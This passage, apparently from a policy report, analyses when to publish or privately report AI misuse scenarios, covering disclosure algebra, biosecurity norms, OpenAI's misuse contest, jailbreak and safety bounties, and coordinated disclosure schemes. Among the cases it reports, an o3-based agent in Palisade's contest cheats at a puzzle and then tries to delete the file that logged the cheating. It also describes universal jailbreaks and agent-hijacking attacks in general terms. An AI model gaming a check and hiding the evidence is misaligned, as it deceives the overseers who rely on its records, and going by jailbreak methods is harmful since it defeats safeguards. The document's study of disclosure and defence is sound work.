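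*Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, 2018) reached a similar conclusion by considering the likely attackers. If they are few and sophisticated, defenders can share easily discovered facts widely, because the attackers probably know them already. But if there are many unsophisticated attackers, publicising even an easy discovery can be risky, since many of them would never have made it themselves.

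AI changes both ends of the Goldilocks zone. The gains that Zhang and colleagues measured among novices suggest that less skilled people can now apply more of what they read. But AI can also help attackers discover things they haven't read about, so the zone may shift toward lower skill levels without getting wider. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026) warns that if research makes attacks cheaper, even minor improvements with no scientific novelty become alarming.

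#### What defenders gain

Shevlane and Dafoe ask the same questions about defenders. If there is only one obvious way to misuse a technology, defenders have probably thought of it, and disclosing it adds little. If a system has many hidden weaknesses, disclosing a particular one helps more. The benefit also depends on how many more people will work on a solution once they hear about the problem.

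Defenders' work helps only if a solution exists. A small change can fix some weaknesses, but others are part of how a system works, and some attacks would overwhelm any defence. Shevlane and Dafoe give the example that publishing nuclear engineering details in the 1960s would have helped India and Pakistan destroy each other's cities, but a centrifuge blueprint would not have helped either country build better bunkers.

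A solution also has to reach the people who need it. A website's owner can fix the site for every visitor at once, but locks have to be changed building by building. In 2003, a computer security researcher showed that someone with an ordinary key to a large building could work out the master key. He wrote that no simple and completely effective countermeasure existed short of replacing the system. Locksmiths called him irresponsible for publishing the discovery, though doing so was normal in computer security.

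### Why software is a poor guide to AI

Shevlane and Dafoe wrote their paper after an argument about GPT-2, a language model that could produce plausible text. In February 2019 OpenAI held back the largest version because it feared people would use the model to mass-produce fake news and reviews. OpenAI called the delay "an experiment in responsible disclosure", borrowing a term from software security.

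OpenAI's critics also drew on information security. Richard Socher, chief scientist at Salesforce, argued that researchers needed access to such tools to guard against misuse, as they did in that field. Two master's students at Brown University built and released their own version to show that a malicious group could do the same. One of them, Aaron Gokaslan, pointed out that software researchers often delay publication by only about a month, while OpenAI delayed for several months.

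Shevlane and Dafoe thought the comparison with software flaws made openness look safer than it was. Engineers can often patch a software flaw within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and many computers install it automatically. Attackers are also fairly likely to find the flaw themselves. None of this is necessarily true of AI misuse, which often exploits the way people normally deal with each other.

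In one case, criminals used artificial speech to imitate a company's chief executive on the telephone. They exploited people's habit of recognising each other by voice, which is too useful to give up. A warning may make people more suspicious, but they may then distrust genuine calls as well.

Automated detection is an alternative, but it has problems too. Researchers at the University of Washington built a fake-news generator called Grover partly to help detect such text. When they used their detector to filter Grover's articles, the ones that got through were harder to detect, unless they trained the detector on many of the new articles. An attacker with the detector could do the same filtering. Detecting fake voices might require a company to monitor everyone's calls, and the detector would sometimes flag real people. Large platforms such as Facebook also employ many AI researchers, who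 might discover a new kind of misuse even if nobody publishes it.

From this, Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would worsen security in "a significant fraction of cases", and more often than in computer security. They did not estimate the fraction. Their argument is a good reason not to assume that openness helps, but it can't show whether publishing a particular paper would help.

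Software also varies more than the comparison suggests. According to *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), a browser such as Chrome can be fairly resilient because it receives frequent updates, but critical infrastructure gets its patches late. An attacker there needs only one flaw that the defenders missed. A bug in a power station's control system may therefore be more like the master keys than like a bug in Chrome.

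### A simple test for publication

A little algebra shows how these factors combine. The test below is an illustration, and nobody has measured its inputs for a real scenario.

Suppose that without publication there would be *A* attempts a year to carry out the scenario, each with a chance *s* of success. The expected number of successful attacks is *A* × *s* a year. Publication adds *a* attempts, but it also prompts defences that lower the chance of success by *b*. The new expected number is (*A* + *a*) × (*s* − *b*), so publication reduces harm only if

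(*A* + *a*)(*s* − *b*) < *As*.

Multiplying out the left side and cancelling *As* leaves *as* < (*A* + *a*)*b*, or

*b*/*s* > *a*/(*A* + *a*).

The left side is the proportion by which defences cut an attempt's chance of success. The right side is the share of all attempts that publication causes. If *A* is 0.02 (one attempt every 50 years) and *a* is 0.01, the right side is 0.01/0.03, so defences must cut the chance of success by more than a third.

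The test omits the harm from a single attack because that harm multiplies both sides. As Shevlane and Dafoe also observe, a more harmful attack magnifies the effect of disclosure, whether that effect is good or bad. This makes a wrong decision more harmful but doesn't help identify which decision is wrong.

The answer depends heavily on how many people would have tried the attack anyway:

| Attempts a year without publication (*A*) | Attempts that publication adds (*a*) | Cut in success needed |
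|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.01 | More than 2% |
| 0.02 | 0.01 | More than 33% |
| 0.001 | 0.01 | More than 91% |

Publishing a scenario is easy to justify when attackers are already working on it, because publication then adds few attempts, and almost any useful defence outweighs them. The case for publishing is weakest when the finder is confident that nobody else has thought of the scenario or soon will. Finders may easily get this backwards, since an idea seems most worth publishing when it is new.

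#### Details and delays

So far, publication has affected only the number of attempts. If it also contains details that raise the chance of success by *c*, the condition becomes

*b*/*s* > *a*/(*A* + *a*) + *c*/*s*.

Suppose *s* is 10 percent and the details raise it to 12 percent. Then *c*/*s* is 0.2, and defences must cut success by more than 53 percent of its original level, up from 33 percent. Leaving out the details removes the *c*/*s* term, provided defenders can manage without them.

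Defences also take time, but attackers can start reading at once. If defences are in place for only a fraction *f* of the period that matters, the original condition becomes

*f* × *b*/*s* > *a*/(*A* + *a*).

Over ten years, defences that take five years to arrive must cut attackers' success by more than 67 percent to make up for the delay. If they take seven years, even a perfect defence is not enough. A longer period would give a late defence more time to make up for the delay, but also give attackers more time to get better tools.

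The test assumes that people attracted by publication are as capable as those who would have tried anyway. The newcomers may well be less capable, in which case the test is too strict. It could also be too lenient if one capable group lacked only the idea.

#### Telling only defenders

There are options besides publication and silence. Suppose again that *s* is 10 percent, and that publishing without harmful details would prompt defences that cut it to 7 percent. That 30 percent cut narrowly fails the test, and the expected number of successful attacks would rise from 0.0020 to 0.0021 a year.

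The finder could instead tell a small group of defenders. With fewer people working on the problem, *s* might fall by only half as much, to 8.5 percent. But if leaks from the group add only 0.0005 attempts a year, the expected number falls to about 0.0017. A private report can therefore reduce harm when publication would increase it, even if it leads to weaker defences.

With these numbers, publication does better than private reporting if the defences it prompts would cut attackers' success by about half or more. Private reporting also loses its advantage if the chosen recipients do nothing, or if the useful ideas would have come from someone the finder did not think to ask.

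### Four cases

The table applies the test to four kinds of disclosure. The entries are judgements about typical cases, and exceptions are easy to imagine.

| What the finder would publish | What attackers gain | What defenders gain | Does it pass? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A software bug, once the patch is out | A way into machines that still lack the patch | A complete fix, which may install itself | Usually |
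| A safeguard flaw in a model on the developer's servers | A method that works until the developer responds | A repair that reaches every user at once, though it may be incomplete | Often, if the repair comes first |
| The same flaw in a model that people can download | A method that keeps working on every saved copy | Better safeguards in later models | Rarely, unless attackers already know the method |
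| A new physical or biological scenario | A goal, and perhaps part of a plan | Vaccines, equipment or laws that may take years | Rarely, if the idea is new and feasible |

The same safeguard flaw could call for different disclosure decisions in a hosted model and a downloadable one. A developer that hosts its model can change it for everyone and watch for people who try the method. Once somebody has downloaded a model, the developer cannot force an update or see what the user does. In the test, *b* is therefore close to zero for copies already in circulation. *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation* (Kembery, 2024) includes downloadable models among several developments that could make AI harder to control and its harms harder to reverse.

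Publishing the flaw in a downloadable model could still be reasonable if the method is common knowledge among attackers. The flaw would then belong in Swire's public domain, where neither side learns much from disclosure, though other developers may avoid repeating the mistake. Anyone considering publication would need evidence that attackers already know the method, because this is easy to assume.

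The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites one study suggesting that attackers currently have the advantage in biology, and that AI may increase it. One study is thin evidence, and biological scenarios differ widely, from outbreaks that existing medicines could contain to those for which no treatment exists.

### Two disclosure cultures

These differences have produced two professional cultures, and people in each can find the other's habits alarming. Jeff Kaufman (2023) compared them in *Biosecurity Culture, Computer Security Culture*, after about a year of working in biosecurity and a longer career in software. Good computer security researchers try to break any new system they encounter. They follow up hints of a weakness even when someone tells them to leave it alone, and later publish a detailed account so that others can find similar flaws. Kaufman thinks this behaviour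 has been very good for computer security but would be dangerous in biosecurity.

He explains why by imagining a world in which computer security never developed. Cars drive themselves and robots perform surgery, all on old software that nobody remembers how to maintain. A determined person could cause immense destruction, but the people who know how would rather do other things. If researchers suddenly began publishing every flaw they found, attackers could exploit them long before anyone repaired the software.

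Biology in some ways resembles the imaginary world of Kaufman's thought experiment. There is no vendor to report a danger to, fixing one danger can take years, and a general fix may be impossible. Kaufman regrets the resulting secrecy because it slows work down and makes it harder to decide which dangers matter most. In his imaginary world, software stays fragile and presumably gets worse for as long as everyone keeps quiet, so silence makes sense mainly as a way to gain time for repairs.

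The caution Kaufman describes is far from universal among biologists. He says it is common among effective altruists, who try to do good using evidence and reasoning, and others who share their outlook. Older norms in biology are even more open than those of computer security, because they developed when the main threats were natural pathogens, which cannot exploit published research. In *Info hazard guidance for biosecurity discussions*, which was adapted for a course on pandemics, Bakerlee and Alexanian (2024) advise people new to the cautious culture. They admit that they too sometimes feel fear and uncertainty about handling hazardous information.

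#### When biologists disagreed

One of three cases that Lewis and colleagues describe began in 2001, when Australian researchers looking for a way to control mice reported that a modified mousepox virus had killed vaccinated animals. Mousepox is related to smallpox, so critics said the paper endangered the public and should not have been published. The Australian government favoured publication, largely because another group might otherwise create something similar by accident. Other experts thought the paper was useful because it showed that a vaccine alone might not be enough, which encouraged work on smallpox drugs.

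Ten years later, a US advisory board recommended against publishing two laboratories' papers on how bird flu might become able to spread between mammals. Publication could help someone make a dangerous strain, but it could also help health workers recognise one in nature. Lewis and colleagues suggest treating nature as one of the "bad actors", since secrecy would have made a natural outbreak harder to spot.

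In 2013, researchers reported a new type of botulinum toxin that existing antitoxins did not seem to neutralise, and withheld its genetic sequence until a treatment existed. As a result, few other groups could work on a treatment. When other laboratories eventually received samples, their tests contradicted the original finding about the antitoxins. Wider sharing might have corrected the error sooner. Lewis and colleagues think at least limited disclosure may have been better, because the toxin was unlikely to be used to cause mass casualties.

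They draw a more flexible rule from these cases, which is to disclose in whatever way gives defenders the greatest advantage over plausible attackers. They also recommend extra caution when the danger is uncertain, because underestimating a hazard can have far worse consequences than overestimating it.

In *On Securing Potentially Dangerous Virology Research*, Schneier doubted that secrecy could work even where it was desirable. Drawing on his experience with cryptography, he argued that neither deleting technical details nor controlling exports would keep the bird flu research safe, partly because nobody can secure computer data well enough. This is a strong objection to relying on decades of secrecy, but a weaker one to delaying publication by months or keeping details from people who could not break into a laboratory's computers.

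### The case for openness

Publicity often determines whether anyone builds defences at all, which the test misses by treating their strength as fixed. Unfixed problems compete for money and staff, and a danger that only a few people are allowed to discuss tends to lose out. Even in software, where the responsible company is easy to identify, many vendors were slow to fix flaws until the people who found them set deadlines for making them public. A health ministry has even less reason to spend money on a danger that voters and legislators have never heard of.

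The political scientist Jacob Shapiro argues in *Strictly Confidential* that officials who restrict information lose the help of scientists, engineers and security experts, who are often better than government agencies at identifying threats. The Cato Institute quotes his warning that locking information away "does not make targets safe from attack". Shapiro and Siegel's *Is this Paper Dangerous?* (2010) analyses when governments should release information that terrorists could use. According to Shevlane and Dafoe's summary, the answer depends on whether terrorists probably have the information already, and on how well the government can use openness to find and fix weaknesses.

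Organisations that keep flaws secret may benefit from the secrecy. Swire expected companies with monopoly power to hide more about their systems than is good for society, and government agencies to do the same because they face no competition. An organisation that says a flaw is too dangerous to discuss may be right, but it would have an incentive to say so even if it were wrong.

The warning about mirror bacteria is probably the best example of publicity helping defenders. These would be synthetic organisms built from mirror images of the molecules in natural life. In December 2024, researchers warned in the journal *Science* that such organisms could seriously endanger people, animals and plants. JCVI's *Researchers call for global discussion about possible risks from "mirror bacteria"* (2024) said that the ability to make them was at least a decade away, although scientists had begun early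 work. A later Think Global Health article reported that, as far as its authors knew, all research aimed at creating mirror bacteria had stopped.

This case does well on the test for reasons that don't apply to many misuse scenarios. No attacker could act on the warning for years, so publishing it led to few extra attempts in the short term. The main defence was for scientists to stop the work, which they could do immediately. A private warning might have missed researchers who had not yet started such work. But the people who stopped were well-meaning, and a hostile group would not have announced its plans or abandoned them after reading *Science*.

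A public warning also needs fewer details than a repair. Zhang and colleagues acknowledged that their study could be an attention hazard because it showed that AI lowers a barrier to dangerous work. They published overall results to alert the biosecurity community, but left out instructions that could help with misuse. *Protecting Sensitive Information* recommends similar self-restraint for analysts who imagine creative attacks, and argues that this restraint does not require draconian limits on speech.

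Withholding details works when they are the main danger. It works less well for an idea hazard, because the sentence that persuades a legislator to pay for defences may also be all a capable attacker needs.

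## Prizes for misuse scenarios and for flaws in AI safeguards

People may be more willing to report a dangerous idea privately if somebody pays them to. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020) recommended that AI developers try "bias and safety bounties" to encourage outsiders to look for flaws in their systems. Most AI safety bounties since then have paid for flaws that the developer can check, such as a way past a model's refusals. OpenAI has also offered prizes for misuse scenarios, which are much harder to check and more awkward to publish.

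### OpenAI's Preparedness Challenge

In October 2023 OpenAI announced a team called Preparedness to track and guard against catastrophic risks from its models. It also launched a contest to learn about risks it had missed and to find people to hire. In the entry form, OpenAI (2023) asked entrants to imagine being a malicious actor with unrestricted access to its models for images, speech and transcription, and to come up with "the most unique, while still being probable, potentially catastrophic misuse of the model". Entrants could give short answers and link to a document of up to three pages. Entries closed on 31 December.

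Up to ten winners would each get $25,000 in API credits, which pay for the use of OpenAI's models in other software. OpenAI also promised to "publish novel ideas and entries".

OpenAI received hundreds of entries in about six languages and graded them on technical rigour, uniqueness, the scale of the potential damage, and clarity. The best ones included a proof of concept and showed what an attacker would gain by using AI instead of other tools.

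The results page announces ten winners but lists only nine, without explanation, giving a name and a short title for each. One title is "Precipitating a financial crisis in a strategically important country", and another is about interfering with a patient's medical dosage. A third, about getting dangerous responses out of a model, sounds more like a safeguard flaw than a misuse scenario.

About 70 percent of entrants stressed that AI could make malicious people more persuasive, for example in online radicalisation or political influence. None of the nine titles mentions either, probably because an idea shared by most entrants would score poorly for uniqueness. Persuasion was the first risk OpenAI listed when it announced the team, so entrants may have taken the theme from there. OpenAI wrote that the contest had helped it find new types of risk, but did not identify them or describe any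 test it had changed as a result.

The 70 percent figure is also some evidence of how often people have the same idea. Two entries picked at random would both stress persuasion about half the time (0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49). But as with the broad categories in Schneier's contest, entries that share a theme may describe different plans.

#### What became public

OpenAI does not seem to have published the full text of any winning entry. It may have considered them too hazardous, or it may have lost interest.

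At least two other entrants published their work. One posted his full entry on a personal website as *OpenAI Preparedness Challenge* (2023) and added a commentary in May 2024. Another, oscaem, shared *preparedness-challenge* on GitHub, a project about the use of AI to influence public opinion. Neither appears among the nine listed winners. OpenAI could keep the winning entries off its website, but it had much less control over what the hundreds of other entrants did with the ideas they had written up.

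The contest seems to have drawn no prominent criticism as an information hazard. When leopold, an OpenAI employee, announced the new team on the Effective Altruism Forum, commenters asked whether the company would stop its research if the team advised it to, and one suspected "safety-washing", but nobody objected that the contest might spread dangerous ideas. Schneier's contest had drawn that complaint, but his entrants posted their plots as public comments, while OpenAI's used a private form.

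### The trouble with rewarding novelty and damage

OpenAI had a sensible reason for each of its four criteria, but meeting them would also make an entry more useful to an attacker who got hold of it.

| Criterion | Why a developer wants it | What an attacker would gain from a leak |
|---|---|---|
| Technical rigour | It is easier to judge whether the scenario could work | A plan with fewer mistakes |
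| Uniqueness | The developer's existing tests may miss the risk | An idea that the attacker probably did not have |
| Scale of damage | The developer can deal with the worst risks first | A more harmful goal |
| Clarity | Judges spend less time on each entry | A plan that is easier to follow |

In the earlier formula for attacks, a scenario's uniqueness increases the number of hostile people who would learn something new, and its rigour and clarity increase the share of them who could make a workable plan. The criteria did not favour scenarios that would be easy to prevent.

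The entries most likely to win were therefore among the least suitable for publication. OpenAI's decision to release only short titles was safer than its original promise, though even a short title can be an idea hazard if the idea is new enough.

Developers still have good reason to ask outsiders, because they cannot test for a danger that nobody on their staff has considered. In the talk *Preparedness @ OpenAI*, Madry (2023), who headed the company's new Preparedness team, acknowledged that his staff would never think of some risks by sitting in a room. He worried that even brilliant people fall into groupthink if they have similar experiences. He thought elaborate scenarios helped widen the search, but that his team eventually had to establish whether each risk was real.

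A contest entry usually can't establish how feasible or severe its scenario is. The form asked entrants to outline an ethical and legal experiment to measure this. That was a good question, but an outline doesn't provide the measurements. A proof of concept is stronger evidence, though it may cover only the step that uses AI and leave out the physical work, where many attacks fail.

Judges who cannot check entries will also tend to overrate the winners. Suppose they grade each scenario's potential damage from 0 to 100, and the average grade is 50. If true damage and the judges' errors both follow a bell curve, and errors account for half the variance in the grades, an entry graded 90 probably deserves about 70:

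50 + 0.5 × (90 − 50) = 70.

Testing an overrated scenario wastes only a few weeks of a developer's time. Publishing it as one of the ten worst dangers would be a more serious mistake, because the label would create an attention hazard.

### A contest for AI misbehaviour

Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, avoided much of this problem in a 2025 contest by asking for entries it could test. *Misalignment Bounty* (Turtayev, Fedorova and colleagues, 2025) describes how Palisade collected examples of AI agents that pursued unintended or unsafe goals. An agent is an AI system that takes actions, such as running commands on a computer. The contest was about what AI systems do without being asked to, so entrants did not have to imagine how a person might misuse one.

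Palisade received 295 entries in five weeks and made nine awards of $250 to $1,000, totalling $3,750. Each entrant supplied a prompt, a description and a sealed software environment. Palisade ran an agent based on OpenAI's o3 model in that environment, and a second language model searched the record of each run for misbehaviour. People then chose the most compelling cases.

In the top entry, the agent had to solve a puzzle without writing a program. It wrote one anyway, and when the game detected the cheating, the agent tried to delete the file that recorded it. Anyone with the entry can run the same test, so checking the entry is much more like checking a software bug than judging a misuse scenario.

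The test shows that an agent can behave this way, but not how often it would in ordinary use. Entrants could keep revising a prompt until the agent misbehaved, and some winning prompts contained nudges. Palisade did not check whether small changes to a prompt would have changed the result.

Several of the eight criteria in Palisade's contest, such as novelty, plausibility and a clear explanation, resemble OpenAI's. Another was "viral potential", because Palisade wanted examples that would spread widely and raise awareness of the risks. Palisade also published a dataset of the submissions. Publicizing the examples was reasonable for this contest, since an agent that cheats at a puzzle gives a hostile reader little to copy. In a contest for misuse scenarios, however, a "viral potential" criterion would reward attention hazards.

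### Bounties for flaws in AI safeguards

For a time, OpenAI's ordinary bug bounty paid nothing for problems with its models' behaviour, though OpenAI did offer a safe harbour, a promise to protect researchers who followed its rules. It later began to pay for some behaviour problems, mostly through separate programmes. The table compares the terms of these programmes with those of the two contests.

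| Programme | Who could enter | What earned a prize | Largest prize |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preparedness Challenge, 2023 | The public | An unusual, catastrophic misuse scenario | $25,000 in API credits |
| Misalignment Bounty, 2025 | The public | A repeatable case of AI misbehaviour | $1,000 |
| GPT-5.5 biology bounty, 2026 | Vetted specialists | A single prompt that defeats the biology safeguards | $25,000 |
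| Safety Bug Bounty, 2026 | The public | A repeatable flaw that could cause material harm | $7,500 |

#### The biology bounties

Under OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026), researchers looked for a universal jailbreak, a single prompt that would get the model to answer all five of OpenAI's biology safety questions from a clean chat without triggering moderation. The first person to succeed would win $25,000, and OpenAI could make smaller awards for partial success. The company invited specialists it already trusted and vetted other applicants. According to heise online's *OpenAI launches bug bounty program for biosafety*, testing ran from 28 April to 27 July, and participants had to sign a non-disclosure agreement. The agreement covered their prompts, the model's answers, all findings and all communications.

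This design avoids the main weakness of the Preparedness Challenge. OpenAI chooses the questions, so entrants don't have to invent new ways to cause harm. Its staff can check a claim by entering the prompt themselves. The remaining hazards are the prompt and the answers it produces, which stay with people OpenAI has vetted.

A universal jailbreak is an important target because someone with no skill could copy it and use it on many questions. But an attacker may not care whether it takes one prompt or five. OpenAI's *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025), an earlier round with ten questions, allowed for this by offering $10,000 to the first team to get all ten answered using several prompts. The 2026 terms had no fixed prize for using several prompts.

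Paying only the first winner may also discourage people from taking part. If 50 equally skilled researchers enter and one of them is certain to win, each would earn an average of $500 for up to three months of work, apart from any partial awards. Some would take part anyway for the experience or because they care about the risk.

Anthropic has run similar programmes. Quinn reports in *OpenAI Launches AI Safety Bug Bounty* that Anthropic offered up to $25,000 for a verified universal jailbreak in 2025. The top prize was $15,000 in 2024 and had risen to $35,000 by 2026. Like OpenAI, Anthropic uses a fixed set of harmful biology questions, admits people by application or invitation, and requires them to sign a non-disclosure agreement. The larger prizes could mean that jailbreaks have become harder to find or that Anthropic thinks they have become more dangerous.

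#### The public Safety Bug Bounty

On 25 March 2026, OpenAI (2026) opened a Safety Bug Bounty to the public. It mainly covers agents that do harmful things, leaks of OpenAI's secrets, and ways around its account controls. It excludes ordinary jailbreaks, but OpenAI may pay for other flaws if they lead directly to user harm and have "actionable, discrete remediation steps". Many misuse scenarios would fail the second condition because their remedies depend on laws, suppliers or public habits that OpenAI does not control.

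For one kind of flaw, in which an attacker's text hijacks someone else's agent, the attack must work at least half the time to qualify. This is a high bar, because an attack that works 5 percent of the time would still succeed against about 500 of 10,000 users. But the rule makes reports much easier to check. To have a 95 percent chance of seeing an attack work at least once, a tester needs five attempts if it works half the time, but 59 if it works 5 percent of the time. A better rule might accept less reliable attacks when the possible harm is severe, and require the researcher to submit a record of many attempts.

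The largest reward in OpenAI's safety programme is $7,500, according to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*, and OpenAI has the final say over the amount. Quinn puts the maximum in OpenAI's ordinary security programme at $100,000. A few days after the safety programme launched, he found that it had paid two rewards, averaging $500. The security programme had paid 417, averaging about $591 over the previous three months.

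By June, the safety programme had reportedly paid for six flaws, and its average reward over the previous three months was $250. That is the minimum reward, so it seems no recent finding had earned more. The security programme had paid about 12 rewards a month since April 2023, based on a count in Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Expands Bug Bounty to Cover AI Abuse and 'Safety' Concerns*.

These low figures could mean that OpenAI's products have few serious flaws of this kind, that few researchers know about the programme, or that OpenAI rejects reports that others would accept. Outsiders cannot tell which explanation is right without knowing how many reports OpenAI received and why it rejected some.

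### Whether confidentiality deters researchers

The biology bounties need some secrecy, at least until the developer has fixed the safeguard. A successful tester will also have the model's answers to five questions that OpenAI considers dangerous. This is another reason to vet entrants, since an open contest could help a hostile one, even one who published nothing.

But confidentiality can hurt researchers, especially those whose careers depend on publications. A winner may get $25,000 but have nothing to show colleagues, while everyone else may get neither money nor a paper. Experience requirements also exclude capable people who have no record in the field. Without the bounty, some participants might have published a convincing example of a danger, but once they sign a confidentiality agreement, the developer learns about it and the public may not.

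In the survey of software researchers mentioned earlier, far more expected regular updates than payment. A developer could therefore make confidentiality more acceptable by telling participants what it did about their findings and when the restrictions would end. It could also publish the number of testers, the hours they spent, whether anyone succeeded, and how long the repair took. This would show, without revealing any prompts, whether the safeguards had withstood a serious test.

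Legal protection would remove another obstacle. The Federation of American Scientists recommends combining AI bounties with safe harbours, which protect researchers who test models in good faith but do not necessarily allow them to publish the results.

In 2025 OpenAI also ran a much more open contest, inviting people to find flaws in gpt-oss-20b, a model that anyone can download. Holistic AI (2025), a company on one of the ten winning teams, said the contest drew more than 600 entries and that its team's entry earned $50,000. The team's write-up is public. Because OpenAI cannot fix copies that people have already downloaded, publishing flaws in such a model is easiest to defend when the model is too weak to help much with serious harm.

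### Designing a prize for scenarios

A jailbreak bounty can turn applicants away before they have found anything, but applicants to a scenario prize may already have a misuse scenario in mind. Rejecting them leaves them with the idea and keeps the developer from hearing about it, which is a reason to let anyone enter. But a public contest also encourages thousands of people to think up attacks that might never have occurred to them, and only a few of their ideas will be useful to the developer.

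A reasonable compromise is to ask only vetted specialists to invent scenarios, and to make a less prominent, permanent offer to anyone who already has one. Some of the specialists could come from government. OpenAI already works with US and UK institutes to test its safeguards against biological misuse. A small group would be more prone to the groupthink that Madry worried about, so the organiser should choose people with different backgrounds.

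#### What to reward

The prize should depend on how much harm the report could help prevent. One rough measure multiplies the damage from an attack by the chance that someone attempts it successfully in the next year, and by the share of that risk that defenders could remove after reading the entry. The figures for these two scenarios are invented:

| | Damage | Chance of a successful attack | Share defenders could remove | Value of the report |
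|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scenario A | 1,000,000 | 0.1% | 1% | 10 |
| Scenario B | 10,000 | 2% | 50% | 100 |

Scenario A would do 100 times as much damage as B, but the report on B is worth ten times as much as the report on A. A contest that rewarded damage and novelty would probably choose A. The measure would give a low score to a danger with no known defence, even one that deserved years of research, and judges would have to guess all three inputs. Even so, the measure would give entrants a reason to think about prevention, and the winning entries would be more useful to defenders.

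#### Who reads the entries

A prize can limit how much detail entrants write down and how many people see it. Entrants could begin with a summary of 20 words, the length of the shortest answer on OpenAI's form. One or two readers would discard duplicates and obvious mistakes, then ask for more detail only when they needed it. If 300 people entered and the readers asked 30 for details, the other 270 would never send a full plan. Biologists would read the biological entries, and nobody would need access to every entry.

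Very short summaries will sometimes hide a good idea, especially if the entrant is not used to writing for experts. Readers could reduce that risk by asking a follow-up question before rejecting an entry they do not understand.

#### What to publish

An organiser should read entries before promising to publish them. It can promise in advance to credit the winners and leave open whether it will describe their ideas. Overall results are usually safer to release than individual entries. OpenAI's 70 percent figure shows what most entrants were worried about but gives an attacker no practical help.

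If a winning scenario has a good defence, the organiser could publish the defence first and a general account of the scenario later. If there is no defence, the entrant may have to accept public credit without any explanation of what they found. That would frustrate some people, but a larger cash prize might persuade them to enter anyway.

#### What happens to losing entries

The organiser has to decide what to do with its copies of the entries and what to ask entrants to do with theirs. A collection of several hundred attack plans would be an attractive target for thieves. The organiser could keep the short summaries, which help it recognise duplicates, and delete the rest after a period for appeals.

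Entrants are harder to control, especially if they are disappointed and have already written something they could post online. The organiser could ask the entrants with the most dangerous ideas to keep quiet, but the request would be a signalling hazard because they would learn from it that experts took their ideas seriously. All entrants should therefore agree to the same embargo before entering and receive the same kind of reply afterwards.

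A small payment to everyone who respected the embargo would give losing entrants some reason to do so. Paying 300 people $200 each would cost $60,000, compared with the $250,000 in credits that OpenAI offered its ten winners. But a guaranteed payment would also attract people who could use AI tools to produce hundreds of worthless scenarios in an afternoon. The organiser could verify identities and limit each person to one payment, but some people would rather stay anonymous when they report an idea for mass harm.

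## Private reporting channels for dangerous AI capabilities

A contest accepts misuse scenarios only while it is open. In June 2024 a group of AI governance researchers proposed a permanent channel called coordinated disclosure of dual-use capabilities (CDDC). They define a dual-use capability as something a model can do that could seriously threaten public safety or security, such as finding and exploiting software flaws without human help. Defenders can sometimes use the same capability. The researchers based their plan loosely on software disclosure and revised it after interviewing 66 experts, many from governments and AI companies.

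### From finder to defender

In their main example, an AI company discovers partway through a training run that its new model has become much better at breaking into the systems that run critical infrastructure. The company, as the finder, reports the result to a coordinator, a central office in the US government, which works out what kind of danger this is and passes the report to the responsible agency, in this case CISA. CISA checks the result, finds it alarming and alerts the National Security Council. Meanwhile, the company tightens its security to protect the model from theft. Agencies then work with the company, using the model to find flaws in several industries' systems so that defenders can fix them. When a hostile country builds a similar model a year later, its attacks achieve very little.

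Finders could also be outside testers, independent researchers or government evaluators. Ideally, the law would require developers to report, and anyone else could do so voluntarily. A report would describe the tests, their results and any safeguards, but leave out the model's design and training methods, which thieves would want.

For triage, the researchers suggested adapting a scheme that CISA uses for software flaws. It assigns each flaw an action, such as "track", "attend" or "act", instead of a score. This is more useful to an official who has to decide what to do next, but users would still have to agree on what the scheme's terms mean. One agency might call a capability "high" risk if it could cause ten deaths, and another only if it could cause 1,000.

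Each type of danger would have a lead agency and a working group of other defenders. The health department might lead on biological weapons and CISA on cyberattacks. If a report fell outside every agency's remit, the coordinator would handle it until a better owner emerged. This rule would matter a lot for misuse scenarios because they often have no obvious owner.

The researchers estimated that the office would need 15 staff and about $8 million a year to handle 100 to 1,000 reports. If all 15 people did nothing but read reports, they could spend about 30 hours on each at 1,000 reports a year, but only about 25 minutes on each at HackenProof's recent rate of about 6,100 submissions a month.

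The researchers expected most early reports to come from five to ten leading companies. They suggested giving trusted reporters an electronic signature that would automatically mark their reports as high priority. This would help the office handle a large number of reports, but a good idea from an unknown person would end up near the back of the queue.

### What changes without a patch

Many software flaws are disclosed without a coordinator, but CDDC puts one at the centre because a model with a dangerous capability may be working as intended, with no fault for the developer to remove. The developer could restrict access to the model, while other defenders could repair the systems it can attack, screen orders for dangerous materials more strictly, or warn allied governments.

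The process puts publication last, to give defenders as much time as possible. It has no fixed deadline like Project Zero's. That makes sense for a danger that takes years to defend against, but it also removes the pressure that deadlines put on slow vendors. An agency could fail to act on an alarming report for years without the public knowing.

The extra time helps only while attackers don't know about the capability or can't get a model that has it. Both can change quickly, since a user may post about the capability online or a rival may release a downloadable model with the same capability. In another of the proposal's examples, many more people could, according to forecasts, build a similar model within six to 12 months, so a defence that took five years would arrive much too late.

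Finders also face unusual legal risks. A tester who gets a model to work out classified nuclear information may break the law by receiving it. Confirming some capabilities requires committing a crime, such as making an illegal drug to check that the model's design for it works. Companies worry that a report could leak trade secrets or lead to penalties. The researchers wanted Congress to offer protections modelled on the 2015 law for sharing information about cyber threats.

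They also hoped to strengthen a 2023 executive order's requirement to report test results to the US government. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, so a new system would need a different legal basis.

### Reporting one flaw to many developers

Other proposals deal with flaws in how AI systems behave. Cattell and colleagues called theirs coordinated flaw disclosure, by analogy with CVD, because existing disclosure bodies had no precedent for judging the impact of flaws in machine learning. *Building Trust* (2024) proposes a central, neutral body to track AI safety hazards as the CVE catalogue tracks software flaws. A reporter would first analyse the problem with the developer, and the body would then give each confirmed hazard a number. A shared number helps people discuss the same flaw, but even a one-line public entry about a new misuse scenario could be an idea hazard.

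Longpre and colleagues built FLARE-AI, a working form for reporting AI flaws, after consulting 49 experts from 32 organisations. Researchers had repeatedly asked them where to report a flaw that affected several developers, and the answer was often to fill in several different forms. The forms they surveyed had between 7 and 53 fields. Only CERT's and Google's included a question about whether the finder had disclosed the flaw publicly or was about to, though recipients said they needed this information to decide which reports to handle first.

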